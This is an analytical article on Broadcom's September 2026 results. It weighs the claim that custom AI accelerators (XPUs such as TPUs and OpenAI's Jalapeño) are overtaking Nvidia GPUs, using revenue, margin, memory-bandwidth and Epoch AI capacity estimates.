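# Custom XPUs versus Nvidia GPUs in Broadcom's September 2026 results

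## What was claimed, and how custom chips differ from GPUs

Broadcom sells networking chips for data centres and helps a small group of technology companies build their own AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in an AI model. On 2 September 2026 it published its results for the quarter ended 2 August. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that shipments of custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs, had grown more than 3.5-fold in a year and made up 73% of the company's AI revenue. Both figures are from StatementDog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

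Eleven days later, the editorial team of Strainer, a Japanese publisher of company-results analyses, drew a much larger conclusion in Toyo Keizai Online's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕* (2026). The headline translates roughly as "Broadcom's results show a change of lead role in 'AI computing resources', and custom chips surpass GPUs in performance too". A sub-heading repeats the performance claim. GPUs (graphics processing units) are programmable processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. In AI the term mostly means Nvidia's data-centre chips, so the displaced leader would be Nvidia.

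### Two claims in one headline

The headline claims both that custom chips are becoming the main source of AI computing power and that they perform better. Either claim could be true without the other. A slower chip can outsell a faster one if it costs less or if the faster one has sold out, and the fastest chip may be produced only in small numbers.

Neither of Broadcom's figures settles the claim about quantity. The 73% is a share of Broadcom's own AI sales, the rest of which is networking equipment, so it excludes Nvidia's chips. The growth figure compares Broadcom's sales with its own a year earlier. A company with a hundredth of Nvidia's sales could report the same two numbers. Testing the claim would require measuring both kinds of chip over the same period and in the same unit, preferably computing capacity or electrical power, because chips differ in speed and sellers differ in their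 mark-up. The total would also have to include custom chips from other suppliers. For instance, Google's newest accelerator comes in two versions, and on the call Tan attributed one of them to MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company.

Anyone making the claim also has to specify whose computing power they mean. Jon Peddie Research, a firm of market analysts, makes a similar argument to Strainer's, but only about hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, and it describes Nvidia as growing too. DIGITIMES's *Broadcom's custom AI silicon takes over the income statement* makes a still narrower claim, placing the turning point in Broadcom's own business, which custom silicon now dominates.

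Testing the performance claim requires running the same AI model at the same numerical precision on complete systems of the same generation, with users waiting equally long for their answers. Specifications alone can mislead. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that AMD's MI300X GPU reached about 620 trillion operations per second in independent tests, against an advertised 1,307 trillion, and so ran slower than an Nvidia H100 with a lower advertised peak. They attribute the gap to immature software. Even with good measurements, the result can depend on the metric, since a chip can perform better than a rival per watt but worse per unit. Tan made the boldest version of the claim on the call. As a seller generalising from a few chips, he told analysts that customers who co-develop a chip for their own workloads "will outperform any GPU".

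### Who makes an XPU

Broadcom uses "XPU" to mean an accelerator that it designs with one customer, which others call a custom accelerator or custom ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). The longest-running example is Google's TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, now in its eighth generation. Other companies use the term differently, and Intel applies it to any type of processor that suits the job, as TechSpot's *Broadcom showcases huge XPU AI accelerator for mystery client* points out.

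Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, shows how companies divide the work on a custom chip. OpenAI (2026) says it designed the architecture around its knowledge of its models and the software that serves them. Broadcom turned that architecture into a physical circuit and supplied the networking, while Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, handled the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

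For its part of the work, Broadcom uses design blocks that it can reuse from one customer to the next. On the call, Tan listed SerDes (circuits that move data on and off a chip at very high speed), chip-to-chip links, memory integration and advanced packaging. Packaging matters because large accelerators now combine several pieces of silicon. Broadcom describes an XPU that joins four compute dies, one input/output die and six memory modules in a single package, using TSMC's manufacturing and packaging methods.

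Nvidia, by contrast, chooses the architecture itself and sells the same design to many buyers, which spreads the design cost. Buyers also get CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, with its libraries and large community of developers. IEEE ComSoc's *Jensen Huang’s Resignation as CEO Creates Uncertainty for Nvidia* explains that anyone replacing Nvidia's GPUs therefore has to weigh software compatibility, networking and the cost of moving existing work as well as the price of a chip. Custom chips and GPUs differ little in how they are manufactured. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, find that Jalapeño's compute die is similar in size to one from Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, and is made on the same TSMC process.

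Custom chips are now less exclusive than their name suggests. In December 2025 余, a journalist at the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, reported that Broadcom was selling Anthropic whole racks of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU that it had developed with Google. According to ServeTheHome, Google now designs TPUs with its cloud customers' workloads in mind as well as its own. Shan and colleagues watched Jalapeño run models from other developers as well as OpenAI's own. They call it a general inference chip and reject the common description of it as a chip for OpenAI's models. "Custom" therefore refers to who commissioned a chip, and perhaps to what class of work it suits, but rarely means that the chip fits only one model.

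### What specialising saves, and what it gives up

AI chips do two broad jobs, training and inference. Training computes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Both consist largely of multiplying big matrices, and a specialised chip is designed around that repeated operation.

Much of the power saving comes from moving data less. Patel and Singh put the energy for a 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. These figures are for an old manufacturing process, but the gap is so wide that the exact values hardly matter. A design that fetches a number once and uses it many times will save energy.

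TPUs do this with a systolic array, a grid of simple units that each multiply and add. Ironwood's grid is 256 by 256, or 65,536 units, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. Jalapeño also uses a systolic array. According to TechInsights, it loads the weights into the grid once and keeps them there while the input data streams through. A GPU has matrix units too, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, but it surrounds them with hardware for scheduling thousands of threads and a memory system that has to serve any program. In Jalapeño, each slice of the processor reads from its own nearby slice of memory. Shan and colleagues say this simpler memory system and a simpler on-chip network save a large amount of power compared with Nvidia's and Google's chips.

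The tradeoff is poor performance on work that does not fit the pattern. Google Cloud steers customers away from TPUs for programs with frequent branching, calculations that need high precision, and neural networks with custom operations in the main training loop. TPU code must also go through the XLA compiler, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU*. Even in matrix work, a very large grid wastes capacity when a model's dimensions do not divide evenly into it. Jalapeño avoids some of that waste by supporting smaller matrix shapes, but it is for inference only, and TechInsights expects OpenAI to keep relying on Nvidia for training.

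A customer also has to commit to a design well before knowing which models the chip will run. OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count from when OpenAI began hiring the team and get about 16 months. Either would be very fast for this industry, but model architectures can still change in that time.

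Each new family of models needs new kernels, the low-level routines that do the heavy calculation, and some of Jalapeño's run to about 3,000 hand-tuned lines. This used to be a strong argument for staying with GPUs, but it looks weaker now. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's engineers, with AI writing much of the code, got three models that were not part of the chip's original production plan running at high performance within two months. If that holds more widely, CUDA protects Nvidia less than it did. OpenAI still plans to keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely, for inference as well as training.

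### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

Google has specialised further by splitting its eighth generation of TPUs into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. According to Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs*, the two jobs now need different hardware because training needs high computing throughput, while real-time inference needs high memory bandwidth and very short delays.

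The memory is HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, a set of stacked memory chips beside the processor that hold the weights and working data. Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from it. A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains is similar to training. Every weight the chip fetches serves many tokens (words or pieces of words), so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before. According to *A3C3* (2026), every new token requires a full pass of the weights from HBM to the arithmetic units, which are mostly idle while they wait for data.

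Round numbers make the effect plain. Take a model with 100 billion weights of one byte each, or 100 gigabytes, and a chip that holds 192 gigabytes and reads 8,000 gigabytes per second. Those are the figures Patel and Singh give for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, and Ironwood's are close to them. For a single user, bandwidth sets a ceiling:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}} = \frac{8{,}000\ \text{GB/s}}{100\ \text{GB}} = 80$$

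More arithmetic power would not speed up token generation for a single user. Ironwood can perform 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations and read 7.37 trillion bytes from memory each second, or about 626 operations per byte. Generating one user's token takes roughly two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic units would be busy about 0.3% of the time.

Operators get round this by batching, that is, by serving many users at once so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. Batching has a limit, because every user also has a key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for the conversation so far, and the chip must read that at every step too. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000. With caches rounded to 1 and 40 gigabytes, the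 ceilings for the example chip are:

| Users at once | Cache per user | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GB | 101 GB | 79 | 79 |
| 10 | 1 GB | 110 GB | 73 | 730 |
| 90 | 1 GB | 190 GB | 42 | 3,800 |
| 2 | 40 GB | 180 GB | 44 | 89 |

A system's throughput is its total output per second, and its latency is the time one user waits. Going from one user to 90 multiplies throughput by almost 50 but nearly halves the speed each user sees. An operator can trade throughput against latency over a wide range, so a throughput figure means little without a stated latency. Memory is practically full at 90 users, but keeping Ironwood's arithmetic units fully busy would take more than 300, even if the caches used no bandwidth. With long conversations, only two users fit in memory, and most of the benefit of batching disappears.

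Real systems can differ from these figures. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. That raises the ceiling for a single user, but a large batch still uses most of the experts. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one doubles the ceiling, as does splitting the model across two chips, minus the time they spend communicating. Ma and Patterson argue that for decode, the latency of those links matters more than their bandwidth. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, which yields several tokens from one reading of the weights. If a test allows any of these techniques on only one side, its results will reflect the technique as well as the chip.

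All of this applies to both custom chips and GPUs, because they depend on the same kind of memory. A newer generation of HBM can matter more than whether a chip is custom or a GPU. Jalapeño has HBM4 and reads 15.4 terabytes per second, nearly twice as much as a B200 with the older HBM3E, but Nvidia's Rubin also has HBM4. Within one memory generation, the gap is small. Ironwood reads 7.37 terabytes per second, which gives it a ceiling of 74 tokens per second in the example, slightly below the B200's 80. But Patel and Singh list about 600 watts for Ironwood and 1,000 for the B200, so Ironwood has about 50% more bandwidth per watt, not counting the power used by the rest of the system.

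A custom chip can also gain by running closer to its peak performance. On a GPU, every memory access passes through several layers, and the chip can hide the resulting delays only when it has plenty of other work to do in the meantime. Shan and colleagues therefore expect a design like Jalapeño's to have its clearest advantage when batches are small and users need fast responses, and a less certain one when an operator fills the chip with work.

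## What Broadcom's and Nvidia's accounts show

Broadcom's revenue was $29.6 billion in the quarter ended 2 August 2026, up 86% from a year earlier. AI semiconductors brought in $16.7 billion of that, up 221% from a year earlier and 54% from the previous quarter (Broadcom, 2026). Infrastructure software, which includes the VMware programs that companies use to run private clouds, added $8.8 billion. Chips for other uses, such as broadband and wireless, made up the remaining $4 billion or so.

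AI accounts for most of Broadcom's growth. Revenue rose by $13.6 billion over the year, and $11.5 billion of the increase came from AI chips. In its guidance for the quarter ending 1 November, Broadcom forecast revenue of $34.8 billion, including $21.7 billion from AI. AI would therefore supply an even larger share of growth, $5.0 billion of a $5.2 billion increase from the previous quarter. That $5.0 billion would be slightly less than the $5.9 billion of AI revenue Broadcom added the quarter before. Broadcom has only six XPU customers, so one customer's delivery schedule can change the growth rate a lot. It plans to publish the quarter's results on 9 December 2026.

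The quarter's sales are weak evidence of how buyers rate Google's TPU 8i, the chip that Tan compared with Nvidia's newest GPU, because most of the XPU revenue probably came from the older Ironwood TPU. According to StatementDog, Tan described high-volume deliveries of only Ironwood on the call, to Google and Anthropic. Production shipments of the TPU 8i had just begun, and Broadcom had also shipped OpenAI's Jalapeño. Tan expected large volumes of the TPU 8i in the following quarter, along with production shipments of MTIA, Meta's accelerator for inference and content recommendation.

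### What the 73% measures

Broadcom's written release includes only total AI revenue. Tan said on the call that XPUs made up 73% of it. That makes XPU revenue about $12.2 billion and leaves $4.5 billion for AI networking, meaning the switches, optical parts and other chips that move data between accelerators. Rounding in the published figures could shift either amount by about $0.1 billion.

XPUs brought in 41% of Broadcom's total revenue, compared with 30% for software. DIGITIMES's narrow claim that custom silicon has taken over Broadcom's income statement is correct if "taken over" means becoming the largest source of revenue.

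GPU purchases can lower the XPU share even though Nvidia's sales aren't part of the calculation. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, told analysts that large data-centre operators who don't use the company's XPUs still use its Tomahawk 6 switch chip, and that some GPU clusters run on its switches. Part of the other 27% therefore comes from data centres that use GPUs. With XPU sales unchanged, the share would fall if operators bought more GPUs and connected them with Broadcom's switches, and would rise to 84% if networking sales halved.

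XPUs' share of Broadcom's AI revenue, about 73%, may not rise much further. Tan expects AI networking revenue to grow as fast as XPU revenue over the next few years. If it does, the share will stay about the same whether or not XPUs overtake GPUs.

### What grew 3.5-fold

Tan told analysts that XPU shipments were "up over 3.5 times year on year" and AI networking revenue "up over 2.5 times". If both figures refer to money, they must mean that XPUs grew to a little over 3.5 times their earlier level and networking to a little over 2.5 times. Read literally, the phrases could also mean that the increases alone were that large, which would put XPUs at over 4.5 times their earlier level and networking at over 3.5 times. But AI revenue as a whole grew 3.2-fold, and its two parts can't both have grown faster than that.

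"Shipments" could mean chips or dollars. If Broadcom were selling many more cheap chips, the number of chips could grow much faster than revenue. The year-earlier split helps to settle which meaning applies. Dividing $16.7 billion by 3.21 gives AI revenue of $5.2 billion in the summer of 2025. Networking revenue has since grown more than 2.5-fold to $4.5 billion, so it was at most $1.8 billion then. XPU revenue was therefore at least $3.4 billion, or about 65% of AI revenue, and has since grown no more than 3.6-fold.

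If Tan's "over 3.5 times" also refers to dollars, XPU revenue was at most $3.5 billion a year earlier, and the two statements fit together with almost no room to spare:

| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPUs | $3.4–3.5 billion | $12.2 billion | 3.5- to 3.6-fold |
| AI networking | $1.7–1.8 billion | $4.5 billion | 2.5- to 2.6-fold |
| All AI revenue | $5.2 billion | $16.7 billion | 3.2-fold |

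If Tan was counting chips instead, revenue per chip must have stayed flat or fallen. That seems unlikely, because Broadcom's XPUs now contain more memory and it supplies some customers with whole racks, which should raise revenue per chip. In the same sentence, Tan called these shipments 73% of AI revenue, which makes sense only in dollars. So the 3.5-fold figure probably measures revenue growth, and nothing suggests that the number of chips grew faster than revenue. XPUs' share of AI revenue rose by six to eight percentage points over the year.

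### Nvidia's sales over the same months

Nvidia's quarter ended on 26 July and overlapped with Broadcom's for twelve of its thirteen weeks. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier. Its data-centre business brought in $89.0 billion, up 117%, and the other $7.2 billion came from edge computing, which covers products such as PCs, robots and cars.

The $89.0 billion includes sales of networking equipment and CPUs (the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators) as well as GPUs. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Data-centre revenue as a whole grew at the same rate, so networking's share of it barely changed.

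That growth rate comes without a dollar figure. But even if half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from products other than accelerators, a deliberately harsh assumption, its accelerators would still have brought in $44.5 billion, or 3.6 times as much as Broadcom's XPUs. For custom chips to match that, other suppliers would have had to sell about $32 billion of them in the same three months, more than two and a half times Broadcom's XPU revenue.

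Kress also divided data-centre revenue by type of customer. Hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion, up 13% from the previous quarter. The other $40 billion came from industrial companies, other enterprises and "neoclouds", which are newer firms that rent out AI computing. Revenue from this group rose 25% from the previous quarter and 138% from a year earlier.

These figures best support the idea that custom chips are gaining ground, because hyperscalers are the buyers most able to commission their own. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue roughly doubled in a year, from about $24 billion in the summer of 2025 (calculated from the growth rates), while Broadcom's XPU revenue grew about 3.5-fold. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was about seven times Broadcom's XPU revenue in 2025 and about four times in 2026. Spending among the largest buyers shifted towards custom chips, much as Jon Peddie Research argued.

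The two categories don't match exactly, though. Broadcom's XPU customers include Anthropic and OpenAI as well as hyperscalers. Nvidia's hyperscale figure leaves out some of the GPUs that hyperscalers use, because hyperscalers also rent extra capacity from neoclouds, whose purchases Kress counted in the other $40 billion.

The XPUs' gains also came against Blackwell, which Vera Rubin was about to replace as Nvidia's best platform. Kress said that production shipments of Vera Rubin began in August, after the quarter had closed.

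### The quarter Nvidia reported in November

In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%. In November, it reported $115.8 billion for the three months ended 25 October, more than $5 billion above the top of that range. Revenue rose 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Data-centre revenue rose 110% from a year earlier to $107.6 billion.

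The customer split is more surprising than the total, because Kress had said in August that neoclouds and enterprises would drive the quarter's growth, with hyperscale growth picking up again only in the quarter after. Instead, hyperscale revenue reached $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscalers, the customers best placed to switch to their own chips, raised their spending with Nvidia by more than a fifth in three months and supplied about $11 billion of the $18.6 billion increase in data-centre revenue.

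The annual comparison is less favorable to Nvidia. Revenue from the second group of customers nearly tripled over the year, to $47.5 billion, which implies that hyperscale revenue grew by only about 70%. In the previous quarter, it had doubled from a year earlier. Part of the slowdown comes from a higher starting point, because hyperscalers were already buying heavily in the autumn of 2025. Still, 70% is far below the growth of Broadcom's XPU sales, and one strong quarter doesn't prove that custom chips have stopped gaining share with these buyers.

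Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter that runs into January 2027. That is 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the new quarter has fourteen weeks instead of thirteen. Revenue per week would rise about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Nvidia's guidance has proved too low before, including in October. For this forecast, Nvidia also assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China.

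### Growth rates against dollars added

Broadcom's AI revenue and Nvidia's data-centre revenue make the fairest pair for comparison, since both include networking. Dividing recent figures by the published growth rates gives the amounts for several earlier quarters:

| Quarter | Broadcom, AI ($ billion) | Nvidia, data centre ($ billion) | Nvidia's revenue as a multiple of Broadcom's | Difference ($ billion) |
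|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 5.2 | 41.0 | 7.9 | 35.8 |
| Autumn 2025 | 6.5 | 51.2 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Spring 2026 | 10.8 | 75.4 | 7.0 | 64.6 |
| Summer 2026 | 16.7 | 89.0 | 5.3 | 72.3 |
| Autumn 2026 | 21.7 (guidance) | 107.6 | 5.0 | 85.9 |

Broadcom's AI revenue is growing faster than Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but the dollar gap between them is widening. Over the year to summer 2026, Broadcom more than tripled its AI revenue, adding $11.5 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew at a lower rate from a larger base and rose by $48 billion, almost three times Broadcom's total AI revenue.

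Broadcom and Nvidia gave guidance a week apart, and both forecast higher revenue. Broadcom forecast about $5 billion more AI revenue in the next quarter, a rise of 30%. Nvidia forecast about $12 billion more total revenue, a rise of 12%, and then added almost $20 billion.

Strainer's headline is about who holds the lead role, so the level of sales counts for more than the rate of growth, and by level Nvidia is about five times as large. A faster-growing company does overtake a slower one eventually if the difference in growth lasts. How soon depends almost entirely on which growth rates one chooses to extend:

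- At the rates of the year to summer 2026, Broadcom's AI revenue would match Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a little over four years.
- At the rates of the summer quarter alone, when Broadcom grew 54% and Nvidia 18%, it would take about a year and a half.
- At the autumn rates, using Broadcom's guidance and Nvidia's actual result, it would take more than five years.

None of these is a sensible forecast. The spread shows that one quarter's growth establishes little, and the quarter that Strainer wrote about happens to give the shortest time of the three. In their longer forecasts, Broadcom's for fiscal 2027 and 2028 and Nvidia's for fiscal 2028, the companies forecast slower growth than the annual rates used here.

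Relative growth is also limited evidence of which chips buyers prefer, because both companies told analysts that demand exceeded what they could supply. Their sales therefore depended partly on how many chips each could get made. A customer who wanted GPUs might have bought TPUs because they were available sooner, or the other way round. Revenue figures don't separate these sales from sales to customers who got their first choice.

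Nvidia's purchasing suggests that it doesn't expect to lose much of its volume to custom chips. Nvidia disclosed in its quarterly filing that its supply commitments, mostly for memory and manufacturing facilities, had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months. By the end of October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, more than triple the level six months earlier. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements, so they aren't a sales forecast.

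### Why XPUs lower Broadcom's margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. It was about 67% for Broadcom's semiconductor segment and 75% for Nvidia. In the prepared part of Broadcom's call, the finance chief, Amie Thuener, gave the segment's margin as about 76%, which would have been slightly higher than Nvidia's, but corrected the figure later while answering an analyst's question.

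Broadcom's accounts confirm the correction. The company's gross profit was $22.2 billion on its preferred measure, which excludes some acquisition costs and employees' share awards. Software contributed $8.2 billion of that, a 94% margin on $8.8 billion of revenue. That leaves $14.0 billion for the semiconductor segment, or 67% of its $20.8 billion in revenue. If the segment's margin had been 76%, the company's overall margin would have been 81%, but Broadcom reported 75%.

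Thuener attributed the pressure on margins to XPUs' growing share of Broadcom's sales and to the growing amount of memory in each XPU. Broadcom makes its best margins on its own designs, but an XPU also contains HBM, which Broadcom has to buy from memory manufacturers. To use invented prices, if Broadcom sells its own part of a chip for $5,000 at a cost of $1,500, it makes a 70% margin. If it then adds memory that costs $3,000 and charges $3,300 for it, profit per chip rises from $3,500 to $3,800, but revenue rises from $5,000 to $8,300, so the margin drops to 46%.

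Memory had little to do with the past year's decline, however. The company's gross margin fell from 78% to 75%, but the semiconductor segment's seems to have hardly moved, even though AI chips grew from 57% of the segment's revenue to 80%. Thuener said that the segment's operating margin, which also subtracts running costs such as research, had risen by 4.4 points to 61%, and that its operating expenses had grown 22% to $1.2 billion. Those figures imply that the segment's gross margin was 67% or 68% a year earlier. Most of the decline in the company's margin came from XPUs outgrowing software, which has a gross margin well over 90%. Chips, with a 67% margin, grew from 57% of Broadcom's revenue to 70%.

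Memory may be starting to affect the guidance. If both segments kept their margins, Broadcom's forecast sales mix for the next quarter would produce a company margin of nearly 74%. Thuener guided to about 73%, which would put the semiconductor segment closer to 66%. That estimate is loose because the figures are heavily rounded.

Tan told analysts to stop focusing on gross margin and look at operating margin, and there is a case for doing so. On the same preferred measure, Broadcom's operating expenses rose only from $2.04 billion to $2.10 billion over the year while revenue grew 86%, and its operating margin rose from 65.5% to 67.9%. However, Broadcom expects that margin to fall to 66% in the next quarter.

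Nvidia faces the same memory prices. Kress warned in August that they would push its gross margin down to 71–72% by the quarter ending in January, and that price increases to customers would then raise it slightly. So falling margins don't distinguish custom chips from GPUs, although the level of the margins does.

At a 75% margin, Nvidia collects $4 for every dollar it spends on making its products. Broadcom's semiconductor segment, at 67%, collects about $3. Comparing revenue therefore exaggerates how much more hardware Nvidia ships. Comparing production costs removes the mark-up. Nvidia's cost of sales for the quarter was $24.1 billion. Broadcom's XPUs would have cost about $4.0 billion to make at the segment's average margin, or $6.1 billion if their margin was as low as 50%. On that basis, Nvidia produced four to six times as much. However, its costs also cover networking, CPUs and edge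 products, and a dollar of production cost may not buy the same computing capacity in both kinds of chip.

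## How much computing capacity each kind of chip supplies

Strainer's headline is about computing power, which revenue measures poorly. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was more than five times Broadcom's AI revenue, but its GPUs probably supplied only about twice as much new computing capacity as Broadcom's TPUs. That estimate is rough and would change with a different measure.

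### Why the measure changes the ranking

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres. Its *AI Chip Sales* expresses capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. An Ironwood TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

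The database also covers chip numbers, power and cost, so it's possible to compare suppliers in four ways at once. These are Epoch AI's median estimates for the third quarter of 2024, added up by designer:

| | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Nvidia as a multiple of Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,066,000 | 559,000 | 142,000 | 1.9 |
| Power of the chips (megawatts) | 664 | 182 | 106 | 3.6 |
| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | 832,000 | 183,000 | 169,000 | 4.6 |
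| Cost to buyers ($ billion) | 23.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 11.0 |

Most of the jump in the last row comes from the difference in price. Google paid about $2,700 for a TPU v5e, its most common chip that quarter, while an H100 cost around $25,000. Nvidia's price includes a large margin and the cost of designing the chip, whereas Google's payment to its supplier doesn't include the cost of Google's own design work.

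Chip counts, by contrast, overstate the capacity of suppliers whose chips are slower. Google shipped nearly four times as many chips as AMD but just 8% more capacity, because its v5e has a fifth of an H100's peak speed. In the first quarter of 2024, Huawei shipped more AI chips than AMD (about 112,000 against 68,000) but less capacity (45,000 H100-equivalents against 55,000).

Newer chips supply more computing capacity per gigawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which it runs for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That computing power is equivalent to about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A million Ironwoods would also need a little over a gigawatt but would supply the computing power of 2.3 million H100s, more than three times as much as New Carlisle.

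H100-equivalents are the best of these units for judging the claim about computing power, but they too measure theoretical peak performance and don't show how close a chip gets to it in use. They also ignore memory bandwidth, which often limits text generation. What they leave out can make a large difference. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

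### How Epoch arrives at its numbers

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys, and Nvidia only occasionally gives totals for its GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates the missing figures.

For Nvidia, Epoch starts with reported revenue from computing products, which has been 80–85% of data-centre revenue in recent years. It splits this revenue between chip models using management's comments on earnings calls, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed shipments up to October 2025, excluding China, which can be used to check the method. Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The Blackwell estimate was too low, but reasonably close for one that relies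 on press reports of prices.

The TPU estimate takes more steps. Epoch starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, takes the part that comes from XPUs, estimates Google's share of that, and divides by the price of a TPU. Nobody publishes the price either, so Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts and assumes that Broadcom makes a gross margin of 50–65%. Epoch estimates that an Ironwood costs $4,600–5,500 to make and sells for about $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same revenue bought 50% more chips.

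The TPU figures are derived from Broadcom's sales by converting dollars into capacity, so they can't be used to confirm those sales independently. Most of the error comes from the conversion.

Amazon's figures rest mainly on its February 2026 announcement that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI had previously estimated about 2.5 million from evidence about two large Trainium campuses, according to its *Changelog*. Epoch also raised its estimate of the capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, but of their number by only 5%, because it decided that Google had moved to faster generations sooner than it had thought. Most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, so small differences between suppliers mean little.

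Epoch tries to count chips delivered and ready for use, which may still be waiting for a building or a power connection.

### Capacity in the summer of 2026

Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The TPUs' combined capacity grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because more of the chips were recent ones. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would have brought in $9.6 billion, or 79% of the XPU revenue Broadcom reported for the quarter ended 2 August. The other 21% could have come from OpenAI's first Jalapeño chips and other customers' XPUs.

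Epoch's method gives a comparable estimate for Nvidia. If computing products made up 80–85% of data-centre revenue, they would have brought in $71–76 billion in the quarter. Epoch estimates the price of a GB300, the later version of Blackwell, at $38,000 to $49,000, so that revenue would correspond to 1.5 to 2.0 million GPUs. A GB300's peak 8-bit rate is about 2.5 times an H100's, so Nvidia shipped roughly 3.6 to 5.0 million H100-equivalents, or 1.8 to 2.5 times the capacity of Broadcom's TPUs.

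Epoch's prices predate the 2026 rise in memory costs. If Nvidia has charged more per GPU since then, it shipped fewer GPUs than estimated, and its lead is smaller than that ratio. The TPU estimate could also be off by half in either direction. Even so, a fivefold Nvidia lead in capacity looks unlikely, because Nvidia receives several times as much revenue as Broadcom for each unit of computing power.

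The ratio of total memory bandwidth would be similar, between 2 and 2.7, because an Ironwood reads from memory almost as fast as a B200.

Custom chips were also gaining quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is around 26% a quarter, compared with 100% for Broadcom's TPUs in their latest quarter. The timing favored custom chips, though, because Nvidia's Rubin had hardly begun to ship and, as Epoch AI notes, the industry may have been in a lull between chip generations.

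Installed capacity changes more slowly than sales. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's chips supplying much of the rest. By May the total was around 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A single quarter's TPU shipments now add a tenth of that total, so the 60% figure may already be out of date. Custom chips would still need several such quarters to match Nvidia's installed capacity.

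TPUs have been central at Google for longer. Epoch AI found that Google held more computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, and attributed this to its TPUs. Tan's case for custom chips as the main source of AI compute relies on buyers like Google. He told analysts that the vast majority of demand comes from the few companies that develop frontier models. Epoch's May analysis suggests otherwise, although it expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their share rapidly. Tan and Epoch define this group differently, since Tan's customers include Google and Meta, which run a great deal besides frontier models.

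### Custom chips that Broadcom doesn't sell

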